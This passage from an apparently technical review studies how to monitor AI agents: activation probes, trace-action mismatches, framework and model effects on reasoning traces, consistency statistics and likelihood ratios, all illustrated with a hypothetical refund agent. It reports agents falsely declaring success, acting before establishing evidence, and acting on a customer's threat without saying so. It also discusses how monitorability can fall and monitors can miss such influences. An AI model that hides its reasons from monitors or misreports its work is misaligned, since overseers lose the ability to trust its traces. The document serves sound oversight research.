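Another approach needs no labels for good and bad actions. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, run an agent several times on the same input and measure how similar its activations are at the same step. They call this similarity representational commitment, and define it as the average cosine similarity across all pairs of runs:

Sim = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] · Σ cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

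Here *n* is the number of runs, and **h**ᵢ is the activation vector of run *i* at a chosen layer, taken at the last token of the step. For three runs with pairwise similarities of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.93, the result is 0.95.

Mehta and Datta tested this with a ReAct agent based on Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. For each question, they compared how similar the activations were at step 4 with how much the number of steps varied across the finished runs. At layer 40, the correlation was −0.348 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16) for the 94 questions with enough data. Questions with more similar activations therefore tended to have more consistent runs, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the variation in consistency between questions. The researchers found this step and layer by searching 55 combinations, though the result remained significant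 after they corrected for the search. The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions and practically zero on hard ones.

Much of the association arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text in their context, which makes their activations similar. The overlap between the retrieved texts predicted consistency better than the activations did (a correlation of −0.63). Once the researchers controlled for this overlap, the activations did not significantly improve the prediction.

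Convergence also doesn't show that the agent is right. If all ten runs of the refund agent misread the record as showing that only one kettle shipped, their activations may be nearly identical and every run may issue the same wrong refund. In the HotpotQA data, average similarity was 0.903 for questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those where it usually gave the same wrong answer. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it doesn't suggest that similar activations are a sign of correctness.

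Activations can become more similar without the agent becoming more consistent. When the researchers inserted neutral filler text at step 3, average similarity at the next step rose from 0.922 to 0.979, but the number of steps varied slightly more. The shared text probably made the activations more alike.

A supervisor could still use low similarity as a reason to gather more evidence. A monitor using three partial runs per question distinguished consistent from variable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, although this test seems to have left out the middle 60% of questions. To compare runs, a shop would also have to run the refund agent several times without making any payments.

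### Checks for a pre-action probe

A shop should test a probe on scenarios that differ from the training data in more than wording before relying on it to stop bad refunds. If the training cases involve threats of bad reviews, the test cases could involve flattery, or a stranger asking for a refund on someone else's order. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* uses this kind of test for code review, with real vulnerabilities of types absent from the probe's training data.

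That study also trains its probes on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognizing what the code is about. For the refund agent, a matched pair could contain the same threat and almost the same order record, with a duplicate charge in only one of them. An agent that gives in to threats would issue a refund in both cases, but the refund would be wrong only in the case without the duplicate charge. The shop should also run identical prompts many times and compare runs that end in different actions, using activations from after the runs diverge.

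Another check is to compare the probe with a vector for an unrelated concept, such as weather. If the weather vector predicts bad refunds as well as the probe, or changes the agent's behaviour as much when used for steering, the result isn't specific to bad refunds. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind by showing models a sentence with two numbers, the count of failed attempts and the duration of the test in seconds. Their measure of task badness rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds, so it wasn't merely responding to large numbers.

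The shop also needs to know how many false alarms the probe would raise in ordinary use, at a threshold chosen in advance. In the household game, flagging the 20% of steps with the highest activation-based risk would have caught 68% of the cheating that followed, with about 125 correct alarms and 1,340 false ones. Most of the cheating in those runs came from one model that the researchers had trained partly on examples of cheating. An ordinary agent would probably cheat less often, so the probe would raise even more false alarms for each correct one.

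## Do the signals hold when the model or the framework changes?

Suppose a shop finds that a probe or a mismatch check works on its refund agent, then upgrades the model or moves the agent to another framework. The agent may then act differently, the signal may appear more or less often, and it may identify bad refunds more or less accurately. Any of these changes can happen without the others, so the shop has to test for each.

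### Three kinds of stability

A simple signal would be a mention of risk in the trace. In this invented example, the shop runs the same model 100 times in each of three frameworks, and the agent makes 10 bad refunds in each.

| Framework | Signal before the 10 bad refunds | Signal before the 90 good actions | Signal in all 100 runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 (40%) | 9 (10%) | 13 | 4 |
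| Y | 1 (10%) | 12 (13%) | 13 | 0.75 |
| Z | 8 (80%) | 18 (20%) | 26 | 4 |

The agent's actions are equally trustworthy in all three frameworks. The signal's average value is the same in X and Y, but in Y the signal no longer predicts bad refunds. In Z the average is twice as high as in X, but the likelihood ratio is still 4. A shop that tracked only the average would investigate Z and miss the problem in Y.

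A shift in the average still matters if the signal has an alarm threshold. If a new framework adds 0.2 to every score from a probe, the probe ranks the runs in the same order and its AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm set at 0.7 now goes off for every run that used to score 0.5 or more. Such shifts are plausible. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* finds that the scaffold around a request inclines the model toward calling a tool, and that the request can suppress this inclination. A framework that inclines the model more strongly could raise a tool-call probe's score on every request.

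How stable an agent's actions are depends on whether we compare only the tools it calls or also the arguments it gives them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the sequence of tools is much more stable than the arguments. For example, an agent run in two frameworks could look up the order and then issue a refund in both, but refund $49.99 in one and $499.90 in the other.

Comparing whole runs also exaggerates some differences. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that once two runs of a task diverge, the agent takes its later actions under different conditions. It groups equivalent states from different runs and compares only the actions that follow the same state. If the refund agent looks up the right order in one framework and the wrong order in another, its next calls will probably differ, even if it would have made the same call from the same state.

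### Prompts, formats and logs

A framework's system prompt can change what an agent does, as it did in the GAP benchmark, and can also determine whether the agent writes a trace. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, the framework instructs the agent on every turn to explain its observations, its hypothesis and its reason for the action before calling a tool.

Some call formats put the reasoning after the choice of tool. In one setup in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the model fills in a form with fields for whether it needs a tool, which tool, what input to give it, and finally its reasoning. As with a `reason` argument at the end of a call, this text can't have influenced the choice of tool. A researcher who compared "reasoning" from this framework with reasoning from one that puts it first would be comparing text that could only explain the actions afterwards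 with text that might have helped to cause them.

Two frameworks that both use ReAct may log different things. In early versions of ReAct, the model wrote its thoughts and actions as plain text. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) implements ReAct with structured function calls and treats the visible text before a call as the agent's plan, without assuming access to hidden reasoning. If a model does most of its reasoning in a hidden block, that visible plan may be only a short note.

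Tool descriptions are part of the prompt too. If a developer rewrites the description of `issue_refund`, the agent may call the tool more or less often and reason about it differently in the trace, and a probe applied before the trace begins may give a different result.

Some differences between frameworks arise only in what they log. *ShellBench* (2026), which compares 59 combinations of model and framework on everyday tasks, had to leave OpenClaw out of one comparison because that framework redacts long tool outputs in its traces. A judge that checks the refund agent's claims against such a log might call a correct claim unsupported because the order record is missing. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) finds that the framework determines which steps leading to a harmful action can be observed.

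### Who started the action?

A trace may not explain an action if something other than the model's reasoning prompted it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) distinguishes steps the model takes on its own, those it takes after a message from the framework, and those the framework performs itself. The framework openJiuwen sends a generic message to continue the task if a round ends without a completion marker. Suppose the refund agent stops because a person needs to approve the refund. If the framework then sends such a message, the agent may issue the refund, although a supervisor who read only the earlier trace would have expected it to wait.

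Dividing the work between agents creates a similar problem. If a planning agent decides on the refund and a payment agent carries it out, the payment agent may write in its trace only that the planner approved a refund of C2. That can be a faithful account of why the payment agent acted. But if the planner approved the refund because of the customer's threat, only the planner's trace could show this. In a single-agent framework, the same model might have mentioned the threat right before the call.

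### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

The framework and provider also determine whether a model can access its reasoning from earlier turns. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and discards it when a new user message arrives. Some frameworks, such as Roo Code and Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages, so the model may lose its reasoning after every call. DeepSeek recommends using non-reasoning models in those frameworks, which would leave a supervisor with no reasoning to read.

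Upgrading the model can also change which earlier reasoning stays in its context, even if the user's own software stays the same. According to *Think or Remember* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops the reasoning from earlier turns, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 keep it by default. OpenAI's models kept only the current turn's reasoning by default until GPT-5.6, which keeps all the reasoning that is available and compatible.

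Whether a model's earlier reasoning is kept or discarded can affect the length and content of each trace. DeepSeek found that discarding it forced the model to work through the whole problem again before each call. This wastes computation, but it could help a supervisor, because each trace contains more of the argument. If the model still has its earlier reasoning, the trace before a refund might contain only "proceed as planned". But *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning in four kinds of conversation made traces shorter in two and longer in the other two.

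The effect on performance also varies. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's paper on its own models, reports consistent gains from keeping the reasoning, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) finds gains of about 2 to 5% for reasoning models on multi-turn tool use. But keeping the reasoning lowered the average outcome in three of the four kinds of conversation and raised it in the other.

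Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separate the effect of keeping old reasoning from the effect of writing new reasoning. Their agent has up to eight turns to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. At times, a background job changes the lock on a file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the event history, which always stays in its prompt.

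When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. Reasoning before each command reduced the rate by 20.9 percentage points, even when the framework discarded the reasoning afterwards. Keeping the reasoning reduced the rate by another 0.5 points, which wasn't distinguishable from zero. In episodes of sixteen turns, however, keeping it reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. A short test could therefore fail to show that keeping the reasoning matters in longer jobs.

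Kept notes can also mislead an agent. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, but a new announcement then meant it was locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it had the notes and in 10 when it didn't. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. A framework's memory summary could have the same effect. If the summary lists C2 as not refunded and a colleague then refunds it, the agent may refund it again.

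To address the remaining errors, Mouseli and Moayedi tried a small change to the framework. They labelled each announcement with its position in the history and told the agent that each was a separate event. This cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75 when it reasoned, but changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. A developer who tested the labels on only one of these models would have misjudged their effect on the other.

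Their results on the link between reasoning and action are more encouraging. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, it acted on that reasoning even when it conflicted with the agent's own history. Filler text as long as the agent's own reasoning didn't provide the same benefit. In this task, the agent's current reasoning strongly influenced its command, although both models were small and the task made it hard to act safely without reasoning.

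### What changes with the model

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared what 18 models said about tools with what they did. Of the benchmark's 1,076 tasks, 310 require an external tool for every part, for example to get live data, 368 require one for only some parts, and 398 require none. The researchers first asked each model which tools it would need, without letting it carry out the task. They then gave it the task in an ordinary tool-using environment and recorded which tools it called.

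They summarize the mismatches as a directional gap:

directional gap = share of tasks with a correct judgement and a wrong action − share with a wrong judgement and a correct action

A positive gap means that the model identifies the right action but fails to take it more often than it takes the right action without identifying it. The table shows the gap in percentage points for two variants of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

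| Tasks | Instruction-tuned variant | Reasoning variant |
|---|---|---|
| Every part needs a tool | +42.58 | +1.96 |
| Some parts need a tool | −4.35 | −9.16 |
| No tool needed | −37.18 | +6.28 |
| All tasks | −2.97 | −0.25 |

On the tasks that require tools throughout, both variants judged the need correctly about 97% of the time, but the instruction-tuned variant acted correctly in only 55% of tasks, compared with 95% for the reasoning variant. The gap between judgement and action was 42.58 for the instruction-tuned variant and 1.96 for the reasoning variant. Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model make the calls it has correctly judged necessary.

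That conclusion fits this pair of models better than it fits reasoning models in general. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but its gap on the same tasks was +44.51. When no tool was needed, reasoning widened Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap from +8.55 to +33.67, because the model more often recognized that it didn't need a tool and called one anyway.

A small gap can also be misleading. Over all tasks, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 variant had a gap of only −2.97 because two large gaps in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o had a gap of zero on the tasks where some parts need a tool, but it got both the judgement and the action wrong in 89.4% of them.

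The benchmark shows that a model's stated view about tools can predict its actions well or poorly, depending on the model and the kind of task. The gap also doesn't measure agreement between a model's reasoning trace and its action, because the model's judgement came from a separate prompt and may differ from what the model would have written right before the call.

When the researchers added irrelevant tools, models got both the judgement and the action right less often. On tasks that needed no tools, the extra tools mainly impaired the GPT models' judgement and the Gemini models' actions. If a shop connects its refund agent to a dozen extra tools, its mismatch rate might rise for either reason, and each would need a different remedy.

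### Why a new model needs a new probe

A probe has one weight for each number in a particular model's activations. Another model's activations may contain more or fewer numbers. Even if the counts match, there is no reason to expect the 500th number to carry the same information in both models.

Suppose someone shuffles the order of a model's internal numbers, called activations, and rearranges the model's weights to match. The model would still generate exactly the same text, but a probe trained on the original model would multiply its weights by the wrong numbers, so its score would be meaningless. Models trained separately differ by much more than a shuffle. A researcher therefore has to record the new model's activations, label its actions, and fit and test a new probe. The best layer and token position may also be different.

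An old probe may still partly work on an updated version of the same model, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights. But the probe will return a score between 0 and 1 whether or not it still works, so you can't tell from the score alone whether it has failed.

If only the framework changes, the old probe still matches the model, but the model may be processing very different text. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 used 256.9 million input tokens in one framework and 3.9 million in another. A probe fitted on short prompts may not work on long ones. The shop would at least need to reset the alarm threshold, and it should use labelled runs to check whether the probe still separates good refunds from bad ones.

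### How training changes what traces disclose

Developers' training choices affect how much reasoning a model writes before a tool call and what it mentions there. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three sets of fine-tuning examples that differ in how many tool calls they contain and how much reasoning comes before each one. Among the runs that still used tools after reinforcement learning, the reasoning before the calls was longer when the model had first been fine-tuned on either of the two sets with more tool calls. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal more of what influenced the action.

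Training could also make traces less informative. Chua and Evans suggested that this happens when developers reward reasoning that reads well. Rewarding only the final result doesn't guarantee that a trace records every influence on the model either, because the model can earn the reward without recording them all. In both cases, alarming traces could become rarer without the agent's actions improving. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that less observable reasoning may make dishonesty harder to detect without improving honesty.

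*Lie to Me* cites research in which monitorability varied sharply across model families. In FACE-Eval, disclosure fell when cues came from tools, by amounts that also varied widely between models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reduced monitorability, so a newer model isn't necessarily easier to supervise through its reasoning.

The method for extracting the signal may also fail when the model or framework changes, as the phrase matcher in Wang's poker study did on DeepSeek-Reasoner. A team that counts only the mismatches its parser finds could mistake a parsing failure for a low mismatch rate.

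### Studies that compare frameworks

No published experiment seems to have run the same models on the same tasks in several frameworks and measured whether their traces are faithful, or even how often the traces agree with the actions. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, from October 2026, says it is unclear how models and frameworks each contribute to what it calls honesty bugs. It proposes comparing several models within one framework and several frameworks with one model.

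The study closest to this question is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on simulated scientific tasks, such as identifying the ions in a sample, across eight domains. Each model ran in a ReAct framework and in one with structured tool calls, for more than 25,000 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled steps in the traces, for example as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and marked how the steps depended on one another.

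In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. In the refund example, such an agent would look up the order and then proceed as if it hadn't seen the record. The researchers conclude that the underlying model determines both performance and behaviour and that the framework contributes little.

In their best-known result, a statistical model of task success, estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the framework for 1.5%. These figures don't show how much either affects faithfulness. The labels also describe how well the agent reasoned, not how faithfully it reported its reasoning, and an agent that ignores evidence may still give a faithful account of a bad decision. Both frameworks were simple loops, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about frameworks that summarize an agent's memory or divide the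 work between several agents.

Other studies compare task success or cost. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares the accuracy of frameworks including AutoGen and CrewAI on reasoning benchmarks, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the framework can reverse the ranking of models. These results help developers choose a framework, but they don't show whether an agent's reasoning is good evidence about its next action, because an agent can solve more tasks in a new framework while its reasoning becomes less informative.

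A few of these studies do measure how the agents act. *ShellBench* finds that frameworks differ more in tool use than in pass rate, so an agent's actions can change with the framework even when its success rate stays about the same. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) likewise reports that models with the same success rate can take different paths through a programming task. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) finds that the same model can behave very differently on risky tasks in different frameworks.

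### Adding tools to a computer-use agent

An experiment by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), *Screenshots or Tools?*, shows how the effect of a framework can depend on the model. They took agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, and added tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. With a suitable tool, an agent can make a heading red with one call instead of several clicks.

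The researchers compared the reasoning and non-reasoning variants of Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 tasks, five times each. Both variants used the same framework, prompt template and pool of 120 tools. At each step, the model could choose between ordinary computer actions and up to 18 retrieved tools.

| Model | Success without MCP tools | Success with MCP tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 points |
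| Non-reasoning | 25.4% | 19.5% | −5.9 points |

The two models' average success rate fell only slightly, from about 28% to 27%. Someone who saw only this average would think the tools made little difference.

With the tools available, the non-reasoning model falsely declared success on 33.0% of tasks, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning model. It also invented tool names 97 times, all in two tasks. The reasoning model invented none, but it made little use of the tools it had, calling one on only 55 of the 309 tasks, or 23.9% of those where a tool could have helped.

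Some of the changes can't be due to tool calls, because they occurred in tasks where the model made none. In tasks with the media player VLC, the reasoning model's success rate rose from 24.7% to 40.0%. In tasks with the image editor GIMP, the non-reasoning model's success rate fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to variation between runs. If the prompt does contribute, describing tools to an agent may affect its work even if it never calls them.

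Fan and colleagues suggest that without a reasoning trace, the model never evaluates whether to use a tool. But the two variants differ in more than the trace, and the researchers present the link only as an association. The experiment measured task success, not whether the reasoning model's traces were faithful. It does show that a result about tools from one model may be reversed in another.

### Statistical measures of consistency

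To tell whether a change in framework affected an agent, a team needs to know how much the agent's behavior varies without that change. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose ways to measure this variation in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They run an agent on a task and on altered versions that should mean the same thing, such as a paraphrase, and compare the results.

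For the agent's final outputs, they average the similarity over all pairs of runs:

*U* = sum of *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) over all pairs / number of pairs

Here *y*ᵢ is the output of run *i*, and *k* is a similarity between 0 and 1. This average is a U-statistic. In the experiments, *k* is 1 if both runs pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. If three of four runs pass, three of the six pairs agree, so *U* is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if only one run passes. If all four fail, *U* is 1, so an agent that always makes the same wrong refund counts as perfectly consistent.

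For the sequence of actions, or trajectory, they use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = similarity among original runs + similarity among altered runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Each term is an average over pairs of runs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 among runs in framework X, 0.8 among runs in framework Y, and 0.6 between runs in X and runs in Y. Then MMD² is 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the similarity between the frameworks were 0.85, MMD² would be zero, because runs in different frameworks would be about as similar as runs in the same one. The measure therefore separates the effect of the change from the agent's ordinary variation.

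The result depends on which measure of similarity the researcher chooses. Raj and colleagues distinguish composition, the proportions in which an agent uses its tools, from ordering, the sequence in which it uses them. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order twice and then issues a refund in one run, but issues the refund before the two lookups in another. The runs have the same composition, but turning one sequence into the other takes two edits (removing the refund from one end and adding it at the other), a normalized distance of 2/3. The first run may be fine, but in the second the agent issued the refund before checking the order.

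Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in the Codex framework and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands. In one experiment on software bugs, they moved the problem description to a simulated issue tracker, so the agent had to retrieve it with a tool.

| Setup | Composition consistency | Ordering consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5-mini | 0.970 | 0.584 |
| OpenHands with Kimi-K2 | 0.931 | 0.549 |

Both agents kept using much the same tools but in a different order. When the researchers gave more weight to later actions, the score for Codex rose from 0.584 to 0.736, which means most of its differences came early. Early differences may matter less, because an agent often begins by gathering information. For the refund agent, a difference in the last call would be the most serious.

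Requiring function calls in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data, was much more damaging. The accuracy of OpenHands with Kimi-K2 fell to 0.1%. The agent generated XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, although the same calls worked in JSON. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the model's training. They may be right, but their experiment can't separate the model's effect from the framework's because they didn't run Kimi-K2 in Codex or GPT-5-mini in OpenHands.

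Their test of whether an agent's outputs are perfectly consistent also has a problem. Under perfect consistency, *U* is always 1, so the test would divide zero by zero. No statistical test is needed, because a single pair of different outputs disproves perfect consistency. For a shop, the size of *U* and its confidence interval are more useful.

These measures cover only the stability of actions. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore the agent's reasoning, and that the trajectory measures also miss details such as the content of a command, so they would not distinguish a refund of $499.90 from one of $49.99. A researcher could apply MMD to stated decisions or probe scores to test whether a signal's distribution changes between frameworks. Testing whether the signal is still accurate would also require knowing which actions were untrustworthy.

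### A crossed experiment

An experiment can separate the effects of the model and the framework if it runs every model in every framework on the same tasks, several times each. The four factors are then the model, the framework, the task and the repeated run. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses such a design for scores on medical tasks, and its method also works for a reasoning signal. Apart from differences between tasks and runs, the average for each combination has four parts:

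average = overall mean + model effect + framework effect + interaction

The interaction is whatever remains after the first three parts. It shows whether a framework suits some models better than others.

Suppose the signal is a mismatch between the agent's stated decision and its tool call. The table gives invented mismatch rates for two models in two frameworks.

| | Framework X | Framework Y | Average |
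|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 9% | 5.5% |
| Model B | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Average | 5% | 6% | 5.5% |

Model A's mismatch rate is more than four times as high in framework Y as in framework X, while model B's is less than half as high in Y as in X. These differences don't show up in the averages, which are the same for both models and only one percentage point apart for the two frameworks.

The interaction for model A in framework X is its actual rate minus the rate expected from adding the model and framework effects to the overall mean of 5.5%. The model effect is 0, because A's average equals the overall mean, and the framework effect is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 points. The expected rate is therefore 5%, but the actual rate is 2%, so the interaction is −3 points. It is also −3 points for model B in Y, and +3 for the other two combinations. The interaction accounts for 36/37 of the variation between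 the four rates, or about 97%. A shop that chose X for its lower average and then picked a model at random could end up with a rate of 8% instead of 2%.

Some of this pattern could be chance. Moving from X to Y adds 7 points for model A and subtracts 5 for model B, a difference of 12 points. With 200 independent runs per combination, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 18 points. With 50 runs, the interval would include zero.

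Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, however, because an ambiguous order may cause a mismatch in every run. Twenty tasks with ten runs each therefore provide less information than 200 different tasks. The researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, and include enough tasks to represent the shop's work.

Rerunning the same framework also shows how much of a difference between frameworks is ordinary variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that studies of frameworks have neglected this comparison. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference in their Qwen model's average success between two frameworks, but the outcome differed in 134 of 570 cases. The model succeeded only in the first framework in 75 cases and only in the second in 59. They counted the majority of three runs in each case, so some of these differences would probably appear if they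 ran the same framework again.

It is hard to change only the model or only the framework. *Skill Roulette* (2026) tested an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model in each of four coding frameworks. The models also differed in reasoning effort, because each kept its default level in every framework: medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5, as in Claude Code, and low for GPT-6.1 Sol, as in Codex. Running each company's model in the other's framework also required a service to translate between their formats. Such a service might drop part of the reasoning trace, so researchers studying reasoning signals should compare what the provider returned with what the framework logged.

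For the refund agent, the experiment should use the same order records, shop rules and tool permissions in every combination of model and framework. The researcher would record the raw calls outside the framework and extract stated decisions with the same method throughout, checking that method's error rate separately for each combination. Missing traces should also be counted separately, because if an agent in framework Y leaves a readable trace in only half of its runs, a low mismatch rate in that half is weak evidence about the rest.

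Frameworks also differ in many ways at once. If the results differ between frameworks X and Y, the researcher could take one framework and change a single feature, such as whether it keeps earlier reasoning or where the reason field appears in a call. To test faithfulness, the researcher would plant the customer's threat in the order record, or edit the trace before the call, and repeat this for every combination of model and framework. Starting each model from the same saved histories would make the comparison cleaner.

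Finally, someone has to judge every refund without seeing the signal, so the researcher can calculate a likelihood ratio for each combination. Suppose model A makes 50 bad refunds in 1,000 runs in each framework. In framework X, 15 of its 20 mismatches come before bad refunds, and in framework Y, 15 of its 90 do.

| Framework | Mismatch before bad refunds | Mismatch before good actions | Likelihood ratio |
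|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 57 |
| Y | 15 of 50 (30%) | 75 of 950 (7.9%) | 3.8 |

In both frameworks, a rule that blocks every mismatch would stop 15 of the 50 bad refunds. It would also block 5 good actions in X and 75 in Y.

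## How much weight should reasoning carry in deciding whether to trust an action?

To estimate how likely an action is to be bad, a supervisor needs to know what share of the agent's actions are bad, as well as the likelihood ratio. If bad actions are rare, even a fairly good warning will mostly appear before good ones.

### From a warning to a probability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the refund agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are bad. A monitor reads the trace before each call and flags 60% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones.

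| | Bad actions | Good actions | All | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60 | 495 | 555 | 10.8% |
| Clean trace | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 | 0.42% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Before anyone reads the trace, the probability of a bad action is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A warning is 12 times as likely before a bad action as before a good one (60% versus 5%), so it raises the odds to 12 to 99, a probability of 10.8%. A trace without a warning is 0.42 times as likely before a bad action as before a good one (40% versus 95%), so it lowers the probability to 0.42%. A shop that blocked every action with a warning would block about eight good actions for each bad one.

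Now suppose the monitor warns before only 10% of the bad actions, and still before 5% of the good ones. A warning then raises the probability of a bad action from 1% to only 2.0%, and a clean trace lowers it only to 0.95%. The supervisor would have trouble telling this case from the previous one, because the number of clean traces rises only from 9,445 to 9,495.

### Warnings and clean traces

A warning in an agent's reasoning can be strong evidence even if it is rare. If 1% of actions are bad, a phrase that appears before only 10% of bad actions can raise the probability of a bad action to 10%, provided it appears before no more than about 0.9% of good ones. Reasoning without a warning is much less likely to lower the probability from 1% to 0.1%. For that, a monitor that wrongly warns before 5% of good actions would have to warn before about 91% of bad ones.

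A clean trace is also weak evidence that an action is good, because models can write sensible text before almost any action. If the agent writes that C2 is a duplicate, the refund may be justified, but the agent may also have misread the record or acted on the customer's threat without saying so (unverbalized adoption). There are fewer innocent explanations if the agent writes that the customer is angry and that it will skip the lookup.

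If an agent's reasoning says it will skip a lookup, a supervisor can also do that lookup. Reasoning without such a warning still contains claims the supervisor can check, but it doesn't show what the agent left out.

### Combining signals

Suppose the shop adds a second monitor that also warns before 60% of bad actions and 5% of good ones. The monitors' likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if their warnings are independent among bad actions and among good ones. In that case, two warnings would give a combined ratio of 12 × 12 = 144, and the probability of a bad action would be 59%.

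That calculation is valid only if the monitors' errors are independent among good actions and among bad ones. Two monitors that read the same trace will often make the same mistakes. If both warn before 50% of the bad actions and 4% of the good ones, their joint ratio is 50/4 = 12.5. The probability is then 11.2%, only slightly higher than with one monitor.

Multiplying also underestimates the risk when neither monitor warns. In the same example, this happens before 30% of the bad actions and 94% of the good ones, so the probability of a bad action is then 0.32%, whereas multiplying would give 0.18%.

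A decision tag, a `reason` argument and a provider's summary may all repeat the same mistaken thought. A probe's score also depends on the same context, and a probe that only detects the customer's threat may fail in new situations. The shop should therefore count how often each combination of signals precedes good and bad actions. It would gain more from a signal from a different source, such as the record of what the agent looked up.

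### Checking what the agent has established

*From Evidence to Action*, by Lin and colleagues, uses such a record, called an Evidence Ledger. Each entry links a fact to the tool call or instruction it came from and to the person, charge or other thing it describes. Software then checks whether the ledger contained every required fact before the agent acted. For the refund agent, a ledger might look like this.

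| Fact required to refund C2 | What the agent has | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| C2 is a duplicate | The order record, with both charges and one kettle | Yes |
| The rules allow refunds for duplicates | The shop's rules in the prompt | Yes |
| Nobody has refunded C2 yet | The refund status of C1 | No, wrong charge |

Even if the agent wrote in its trace that it had checked everything, the refund would still be unsupported. The ledger also rejects outdated facts. In tests, the software rejected all 20 cases with evidence about the wrong thing and all 30 with outdated evidence.

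The benchmark covers customer service, engineering, law and finance, research, smart homes and healthcare. Some cases need one action, some need several, and in others the agent should investigate and then do nothing. Each of the five models ran in a framework associated with its developer and in a simple ReAct framework shared by all five. The table gives percentages for the developer's framework first. Its last two columns cover only cases that require a single action.

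| Model | Overall success | Acted before establishing the evidence | Succeeded after establishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 / 63.4 | 38.8 / 43.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4 / 61.0 | 45.8 / 50.4 | 97.2 / 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0 / 57.5 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 100.0 / 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0 / 63.9 | 37.3 / 37.0 | 97.5 / 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7 / 41.0 | 66.9 / 46.3 | 97.7 / 93.2 |

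In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where the agents acted, they acted too early. Once they had the evidence, they usually acted correctly. Some of that success may come from easier cases, because an agent is more likely to finish investigating when there is little to find.

These aren't rates of harmful actions, because an early action counts as a failure here even if it is right. But they suggest that 1% can be far too low a starting point if "bad" includes "unsupported". If 40% of actions were bad, an action would still have a 22% chance of being bad after the better of the two invented monitors found no problem in its trace.

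A second model can be useful for reviewing an action, but someone has to make sure that it receives the right records. On 100 matched cases, three of the configurations recognized a valid action 95% to 99% of the time when they received all the evidence, but succeeded in only 28% to 52% of the cases when they had to investigate and act. Much of this gap probably comes from having to construct the action. In another test, the agents only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action, whether they were given the evidence or had to gather it. The gap was then 5 to 22 percentage points in seven configurations, and the eighth did better when it gathered the evidence itself.

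### Acting without the decisive record

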